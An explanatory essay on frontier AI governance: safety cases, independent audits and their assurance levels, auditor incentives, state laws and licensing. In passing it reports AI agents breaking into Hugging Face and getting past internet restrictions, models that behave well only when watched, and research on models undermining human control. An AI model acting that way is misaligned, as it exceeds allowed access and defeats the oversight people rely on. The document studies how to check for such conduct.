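The simplest argument, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, is that the model is incapable of causing the harm. A team of specialists works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, designs easier tasks that any such plan would require, and shows that the model fails them even after training meant to make it succeed. The team must also argue that its members are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the model's users will be, which is difficult when users have months to build better tools.

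In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if left alone and claims that safeguards will stop it from causing harm. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try the most harmful strategy available to them, and has specialists check whether it would work. The argument can hold even if the model has bad intentions, but only if the specialists think of the strategies that a very capable model might find.

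In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. The evidence is good behaviour across many situations, so it has all the weaknesses of test evidence. Developers could strengthen the argument by showing that the model isn't just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or by examining its internals to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expected both to require fundamental research advances.

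Finally, a developer could make a deference argument, which appeals to credible AI advisers. These are AI systems that judge the safety of other AI systems at least as well as human experts do. Regulators already rely on the judgement of human specialists, so there is a precedent for this. But somebody must first make a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, and a mistake in that argument would affect every system the adviser approved.

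Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models improved. For hacking, the inability argument no longer works for some models, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a mixture of the next two types. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once a model has wider access. None of the sixteen example arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated received full marks on all three of their criteria: how soon developers could use the argument, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would work for very powerful systems.

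### Five claims at 95%

Suppose a developer wants to show that, for the next six months, its model will not enter any computer system without authorisation. A short case could rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would end the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified every realistic way in which the model could break the rule. | Reviews by outside security specialists; records of past incidents | An incident of a kind that is not on the list |
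| All of the model's internet traffic passes through a permission layer. | A network inspection; a formal proof about the layer's code | A change to the network |
| The layer admits the model only to systems whose owners have agreed. | Written permissions, compared with the approved list | An owner's withdrawal of permission |
| On those systems, the model stays within the access it has. | Test runs; monitoring that can halt the model | One confirmed breach |
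| The model and its tools remain as they were when the developer tested them. | A locked version; a log of changes | An update, a new tool or the end of the six months |

The safety case needs all five claims to be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't independent, the probability could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two claims are ever false together, because the five 5% chances of error then add up to 25%. It is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, for example because they all depend on the competence of the same security team.

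Five claims that each look solid therefore leave about a 23% chance that at least one is false. The probability of a break-in may be lower, because the model may never find the flaw. If a flaw led to a break-in one time in ten, the risk would be about 2.3%, but the one-in-ten figure would itself need evidence. Without that evidence, a regulator can say only that the risk is at most 23%, and even that assumes that the five claims, if all true, would rule out a break-in.

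Comparing the 77% directly with a legal threshold would be a mistake. To keep the total doubt below one in 100,000 without assuming independence, the reviewer would have to be 99.9998% sure of each claim. Nobody can honestly be that sure that they have thought of every way to break into a computer system. A regulator who insisted on that figure would either reject every application or encourage developers to overstate their confidence to reach it.

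The number is more useful for deciding what to do next. Raising one claim from 95% to 99% lifts the combined figure only to about 81%, so a developer gains little by improving its permission layer and neglecting the rest. Raising all five to 99% lifts it to 95%. The regulator could also limit its approval to reflect the remaining doubt, by allowing a trial on a few hundred networks whose owners have volunteered and kept backups, but refusing a general release.

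A second argument for the same conclusion can help more. If it were independent of the first and also had a 77% chance of being sound, the chance that both were unsound would be only about 5%. But the two arguments may miss the same things. If the specialists who missed a route when designing the safeguards also designed the tests, the second argument may add almost nothing.

### Who carries the burden

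A developer can write a safety case voluntarily, without anyone having the right to reject it. *Affirmative safety* proposes giving regulators that right. They would choose the categories of risk and an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below those levels. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers propose their own levels. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major national security risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks and for widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for a significant increase in discrimination, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Its table gives no time period for these figures, which a real rule would need.

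Developers would support their case with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the organisation's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. The paper suggests an experiment on internal workings in which an examiner prepares 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they think someone is watching. The developer must pick these out using inputs on which all 100 behave identically, so it has to rely on what it can see inside them. The paper acknowledges that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

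That admission supports the most common objection to requiring safety cases. No developer currently knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, so a requirement to do so would ban such models if the regulator enforced it strictly. Under lax enforcement, developers would submit thousands of pages that prove something narrow, such as that the model never uses a racial slur, and only companies with large compliance departments could afford to take part.

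Supporters reply that the required confidence can rise with the stakes. Clymer and colleagues recommend this, citing the risk matrix used in civil aviation, which requires more severe events to be rarer. A developer can already make a respectable case for a small model with no access to tools, using only an inability argument. The proposal therefore would not ban AI development in general, but it would ban a model that could cause a catastrophe until somebody produced evidence that it was safe enough, and Russell accepted this when he told the Senate "so be it".

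OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability threshold, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds could move as confidence in safety techniques grew. They left open who would enforce this. They would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

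Under any sliding scale, the evidence may get weaker just as the rule requires more of it. OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and for that reason it wants the criteria for the first threshold to concentrate on monitoring. If the evidence does weaken, no developer could comply past a certain level of capability, and the regulator would face heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence.

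### Offshore oil and the Nimrod

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and from 1992 British regulations required one. An operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it controls them. It may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the case, and it must revise the case before making a material change.

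No British installation has since had a disaster on that scale. It is hard to know how much safety cases contributed, because the government also moved offshore safety to a new regulator and required better emergency shutdown valves. Operators had a great advantage over AI developers because engineers already understood how gas leaks, spreads and burns. The safety case made operators apply this knowledge to each platform.

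In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the Ministry and QinetiQ had not noticed or had not insisted on answers.

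Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as a document to complete and looked for reasons to confirm what they already believed. AI developers may be tempted to make the same assumption about a model whose predecessors did no great harm, even though those predecessors have a far shorter record.

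The Nimrod Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and keeping them short enough for people to read. Clymer and colleagues go further, using "risk case" to mean a separate document arguing that the system is dangerous. They suggest that a regulator review it alongside the developer's safety case, as if the system were on trial. This would work only if the critics had enough access and expertise to make a serious case. Even then, a regulator might side with the developer too readily, but it could not claim that nobody had raised the objections.

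### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its agents got past internet restrictions. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

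The guidelines have three parts, covering technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists technical measures to avoid rewarding models for cheating, and to contain and monitor them during training. A developer would track how often its models recognise that they are being tested, and set the rate at which a training run would be blocked. It would keep records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter. A serious alert would go to a person on call and could pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply only to training with reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them fully and still have no safety case for using the model internally or selling it.

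The company procedures are more directly relevant to the Nimrod problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the proposal, notes that the procedures include written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), each senior reviewer should be able to veto a run, and the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Making particular people responsible should discourage them from signing a document they haven't read, although all of them would still work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

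Mowshowitz considers the proposal far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that it relies on listing the risks. The first claim in the table above has the same weakness, since the developer can be no more confident in the whole case than it is that the list is complete.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. It said it had tightened security and cut off internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,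 but they had not verified the fixes. A safety case reviewer would have to record such a fix as the developer's claim until someone had checked it.

That autumn, OpenAI also dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff. Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three protest against their dismissal. They write that it has left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and unsure of the rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI's reported reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a procedure that depends on written dissent works only if employees believe they can dissent safely.

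On 18 November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company did not appear to have published a completed case by the end of that month, so outsiders could not judge whether its documents contain an argument that a model is safe enough or only a list of precautions.

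Some outsiders are examining parts of the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to give the research organisation Transluce access to safety case documentation during a six-week study of its alignment evaluations. Transluce will not be allowed to publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control, whether demanding tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. A trustworthiness argument for OpenAI's models would need a satisfactory answer to each question. Apollo Research plans to publish its findings and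 the limits on its work.

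## Independent auditors

OpenAI chose to give Apollo Research access, but another developer could refuse. Lawmakers in Illinois and California want more regular checks, closer to the yearly audit of a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for such audits. Under its definition, outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and might expect to be hired as auditors.

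### From engagement to report

An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope, its objectives and the auditor's responsibilities. If the lead auditor lacks some of the necessary expertise, it brings in specialists, for example in biological weapons or network security, and remains responsible for the whole audit. The auditor also needs criteria for assessing the developer. These can come from the law, technical standards, common industry practice or the developer's own safety framework.

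The criteria are the least developed part of the process. Accountants work from detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue, but Brundage and colleagues observe that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The state laws do little to fill the gap, since they mostly require developers to describe their approach to a list of topics. If a developer promises "appropriate" network restrictions in its framework, an auditor can check that the restrictions exist but must rely on professional judgement to decide whether they are appropriate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and definitions of failure, so that they do more than confirm tests the company picked. That makes sense while standards are immature, but it means two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

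For a modest audit, the developer then lets the auditor use several versions of the model, with the safety filters on or off, through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model. The developer also shares some internal documents. For a deeper audit, it also provides samples of training and testing logs, information about past incidents, records of release decisions and an account of how the company has used its computing hardware.

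The auditor runs evaluations like those described earlier, but the rest of its work is more investigative. It repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests to see whether the results match what the company reported. It compares release checklists with the written policy and asks staff in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice. It also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers are using.

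Even an accurate audit can give a false picture of a company if it covers only part of it. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot but also an internal research model with wider permissions and weaker monitoring. Its public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to consider the whole company, including its hardware and management.

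Before finishing, the auditor shows the developer its draft findings so that the developer can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor records any objections. The final report gives the scope, the exclusions and the reasons for them, the conclusions with any reservations, and the auditor's level of confidence in them. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw unfavourable conclusions if the developer refuses access without a good reason. The developer's directors, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example because the developer had given the model a new tool.

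### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; an API, some documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. | The model has abilities that only expert prompting would reveal, or the company's practice differs from its documents. |
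| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, safety cases and wider interviews | The company's test results held up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model. | The problem lies in an area the auditor did not sample, or the company has hidden a training run. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | Someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment, or several parties have colluded. |
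| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them. | The company has found a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks. |

The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Skilled auditors are scarce, and some of the methods don't exist yet. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

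They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it.

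Catching carelessness is valuable, and a careful outsider might have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. But someone who thinks a developer would lie about its models will learn little from an AAL-1 report. Financial auditors already face an "expectations gap", because the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise less. Readers could easily make the same mistake about a report that found no glaring problems with a model.

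To check the requirement that a model must not enter computer systems without authorisation, an AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the promised network restrictions were in place, that they blocked the forbidden connections the auditor tried, that the logs it sampled showed no breach, and that the company had investigated past alerts as its policy required. The auditor could not conclude that the restrictions were sufficient, because the model might find a route that neither the developer nor the auditor had considered, and no agreed standard specifies how many restrictions are enough. The public summary should therefore state only that the controls worked as described when tested, which does not guarantee that the model will never enter a system without authorisation.

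### What outside testing misses

The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. One with white-box access can also examine the weights and the internal calculations behind each output. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

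A model that refuses every request to write an attack program may be unable to write one, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. The refusals alone don't show which is true. An auditor with deeper access can retrain a copy of the model to stop it from refusing, then measure its ability to write such programs.

Internal access also helps an auditor look for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. An auditor without it has to try an input, look at the answer and try again. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to the input would make a forbidden answer more likely, and use that to guide the search. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that no such inputs exist when the auditor lacks internal access.

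An auditor who saw only a model's answers would probably miss some problems that the developer's documents might reveal. For example, the developer might have run a test six times and published the best result, or included the test questions in the training data.

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, because a leak of the weights would be expensive and possibly dangerous, and an auditor with several clients might carry trade secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use, such as having auditors work on the company's premises with monitored computers, or putting sensitive files in a "clean room" that only a few approved people can enter, as companies often do before a merger. Software that would protect both the developer's model and the auditor's private tests is less mature. OpenMined, which builds such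 software, has tried it with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Deep access achieves little if the auditor would prefer not to find problems. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was a failure even though it had an independent adviser.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid these auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative.

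They randomly divided 473 plants into two roughly equal groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, each plant received a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A separate technical team visited some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular people. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21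 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and the chance of a second check all at once, so it doesn't show how much each change would achieve alone. The second check may also be harder to reproduce in AI audits, because much of the work is judging whether a plan is adequate, whereas a technician can return to a chimney a few days later and take a comparable reading. A second team could still rerun the tests, reread a sample of documents and question the same staff, and an auditor who expected this would have a reason to be careful.

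Credit-rating agencies worked under the old Gujarat arrangement on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that turned mortgages into bonds paid an agency to rate them and could take its business to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those that received it in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The agencies' models were also at fault, because they underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, but banks had little reason to hire an agency with a more pessimistic model.

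In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to such bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Investors could at least see which bonds defaulted, so the agencies' errors eventually became visible. An AI auditor who approved a dangerous model might never learn of the mistake, because most models that are dangerous will probably not cause a disaster in any given year.

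Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that AI auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor that offends a developer risks losing its access as well as its fee.

The small number of AI developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions consider an auditor's independence at risk once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least 11 to keep each below 10%. The National Law Review estimates that the Illinois law, which covers the largest developers, applies to only a handful of companies. An AI auditor would therefore need plenty of other work or a more lenient limit.

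Experts are also scarce. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services respectively. There is nothing improper about these moves. A long waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it would exclude many of the people who know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees to do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who holds no direct shares in the company.

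### The new rules on audits

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, SB 315 requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report and give the state the report itself on request.

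SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has an established body of such rules, but frontier AI doesn't yet. Lawyers also differ in how they describe the audit. According to Mondaq, auditors would examine the model's risks and the measures against them, while according to the National Law Review, they would check compliance with the developer's safety framework. Checking compliance is much easier, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, so developers could still choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

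California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not yet require audits. According to Mondaq's summary, AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

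SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. An analysis for the California Assembly called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. The organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

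On 18 September, Newsom brought the deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). State officials must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and start registering auditors by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for advice on at least four changes to the law. Three would have verification organisations work inside large developers' laboratories, verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file, and keep checking that a "kill switch" for frontier models works. The fourth would widen the definition of the safety incidents that developers must report.

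The resulting report, published in November, largely met the objections to earlier audit schemes. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke an organisation's licence for lack of independence or expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, which was a central feature of the Gujarat experiment.

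These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted a bill requiring outside oversight of large developers, and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Singer and colleagues also think that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators, and even if the bill passes, new auditors will need more than a month to gain experience.

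The federal government has relied on a promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to Mondaq, it describes four layers of checking. The company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

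The accord is voluntary and leaves most details to the companies. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test methods and no duty to publish anything, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, keep the report private and still honour its commitment. The board committee is still useful, because bad news would reach the directors who oversee management. The signatories acknowledged that these steps might later become law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would require independent audits nationwide.

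Two of the signatories had made a more specific promise earlier that month, to host outside evaluators inside their companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research and Transluce, described earlier, are early examples. Embedded evaluators can follow decisions as the company makes them and question the people involved, which a tester with only API access cannot do. Their access resembles that of an AAL-3 audit but lasts weeks or months instead of years. The company also decides whom to invite and, as Transluce's terms show, can restrict what the evaluators publish.

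### Protection from lawsuits

SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm that its AI model caused, an audit under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An early version of the bill offered far more protection and would have given a certified developer a defence against some claims for injury and property damage.

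Strong legal protection for certified developers might be worth granting because the threat of a lawsuit can be too weak to make them take worthwhile precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves society an expected $25 million, so the developer ought to take it. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, the precaution saves the company only $5 million in expected damages, less than it costs. An auditor could require the precaution for certification, and the developer would have a reason to agree if the certificate protected it in court.

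Protection could also make developers more candid. A company that expects every criticism in an audit report to help a future plaintiff has a reason to commission a narrow audit. Since courts have very little basis for deciding what reasonable care means for a frontier model, setting clear criteria in advance might improve safety more than a verdict years after the harm.

The same figures support the opposite case if the developer can pay the full $5 billion. Spending $10 million would then save it $25 million in expected damages, so it would take the precaution without an auditor's advice. Liability also gives it a reason to look for every hazard, including those missing from the auditor's list. A developer with complete protection from liability would lose that reason and might take only the precautions the auditor demanded, leaving victims to bear the losses from anything the auditor had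 missed.

Protection would also make a certificate more valuable, which would increase the pressure on auditors to grant it. Credit rating agencies came under similar pressure when financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

For now, the case against a complete shield is stronger. Audit criteria for frontier AI are thin, developers mostly choose their own auditors, and an AAL-1 auditor takes too much on trust for its opinion to settle whether a company was careful. The bankruptcy argument is strong for catastrophes, but it supports requiring audits at least as well as rewarding them. A legislature that still wanted to offer a reward could limit it to deep audits by state-assigned auditors and withdraw it from any developer that had concealed evidence. SB 813 lets judges draw such distinctions case by case. Its wording might also hurt a developer, because a report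 that warned of the fault that later caused the harm would presumably be relevant too.

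## Regulators and licensing

A developer that receives a critical audit can usually release its model anyway. Under a licensing system, it would need a regulator's permission first, as drug companies and nuclear operators already do. No law in the United States or the European Union requires a licence for frontier models, but several proposals from 2026 would introduce a licence or something close to it.

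### From application to withdrawal

A licensing law first has to settle when a developer must apply. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would impose requirements at several stages. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new government department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

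Refusing a license before training costs the developer little, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Just before release, the regulator can test the finished model, but the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and the weights are already at risk of theft.

The developer supports its application with evidence, such as test results, a safety case and an auditor's report, and gives the regulator access to the model. Reviewers then check the evidence much as an auditor would and look for hazards missing from the application. One proposal discussed below gives them thirty days, which would be long enough to repeat METR's time horizon measurement, but a thorough audit takes months. The law must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision, because an understaffed regulator will approve models by default if developers may then go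 ahead, and block them by default if developers must keep waiting.

A regulator can also approve a model with conditions, such as limiting the licence to certain customers, forbidding the developer to connect the model to certain tools, or requiring monitoring. Like any approval based on a safety case, the licence should expire unless the regulator renews it, and new evidence could end it sooner. A developer refused a licence needs written reasons and a right of appeal, since officials could otherwise use licensing to punish a company they disliked.

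A regulator might enforce a ban on models entering computer systems without authorisation by licensing a web-browsing agent for six months at a time. The licence would require all the agent's traffic to pass through a permission layer, and one confirmed breach would suspend the licence. It would also have to cover the developer's own tests, since OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

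### How many dangerous models get through

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for licensing and 100 of them (10%) are dangerous. The review stops 80% of the dangerous models but also wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. It therefore approves 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so about 2.4% of the approved models are dangerous.

More generally, let *d* be the share of submitted models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the review stops, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly refuses. The share of approved models that are dangerous is then:

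*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The result depends heavily on how good the tests are. The table keeps *d* and *f* at 10% and changes only *s*.

| Dangerous models that the review stops | Dangerous models approved, out of 100 | Dangerous share of all approved models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 80 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 10% |

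In the last row, reviewers refuse dangerous and safe models at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Developers would bear all the costs of licensing, and the public might wrongly believe that someone had checked the models.

The result also depends on what share of the submitted models are dangerous, which no regulator knows in advance. If the share were 30%, 8.7% of the models approved by the original review would be dangerous. But licensing can also lower the share submitted, because a developer that expects a refusal has a reason to fix a model or abandon it. If this halved the share to 5%, about 1.2% of approved models would be dangerous, with no improvement in the tests.

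Repeated applications can raise the share of approved models that are dangerous. Suppose a refused developer can apply twice more without changing anything, and each review makes its mistakes independently. About 49 of the 100 dangerous models would eventually pass, along with nearly all the safe ones, and the dangerous share would rise to about 5%. This estimate is pessimistic, because in practice reviewers would often catch the same fault again. Regulators still have good reason to make a refused developer show what it has changed.

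Wrong refusals are also common in this example. The review refuses 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Officials may worry less about these mistakes than about wrong approvals, because a dangerous model that causes harm leads to hearings and headlines, while few people notice the benefits lost when a safe model stays off the market. However, some applicants for AI licences would be among the richest companies in the world, and could put a lot of pressure on a regulator to approve their models.

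### Who would grant the licence

The Sanders-Casar bill would give responsibility for regulating advanced AI to a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect powerful models before release and order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation, and some individuals who recklessly broke it could face up to 20 years in prison.

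The bill would also pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. During the pause, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, that might stop a developer from fixing a safety fault. Congress could also prolong the pause indefinitely, without voting to do so, by refusing to fund the department. The bill went to committees in both chambers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

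Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a less forceful institution in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The leading AI companies would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for safety and security. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests proved effective, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

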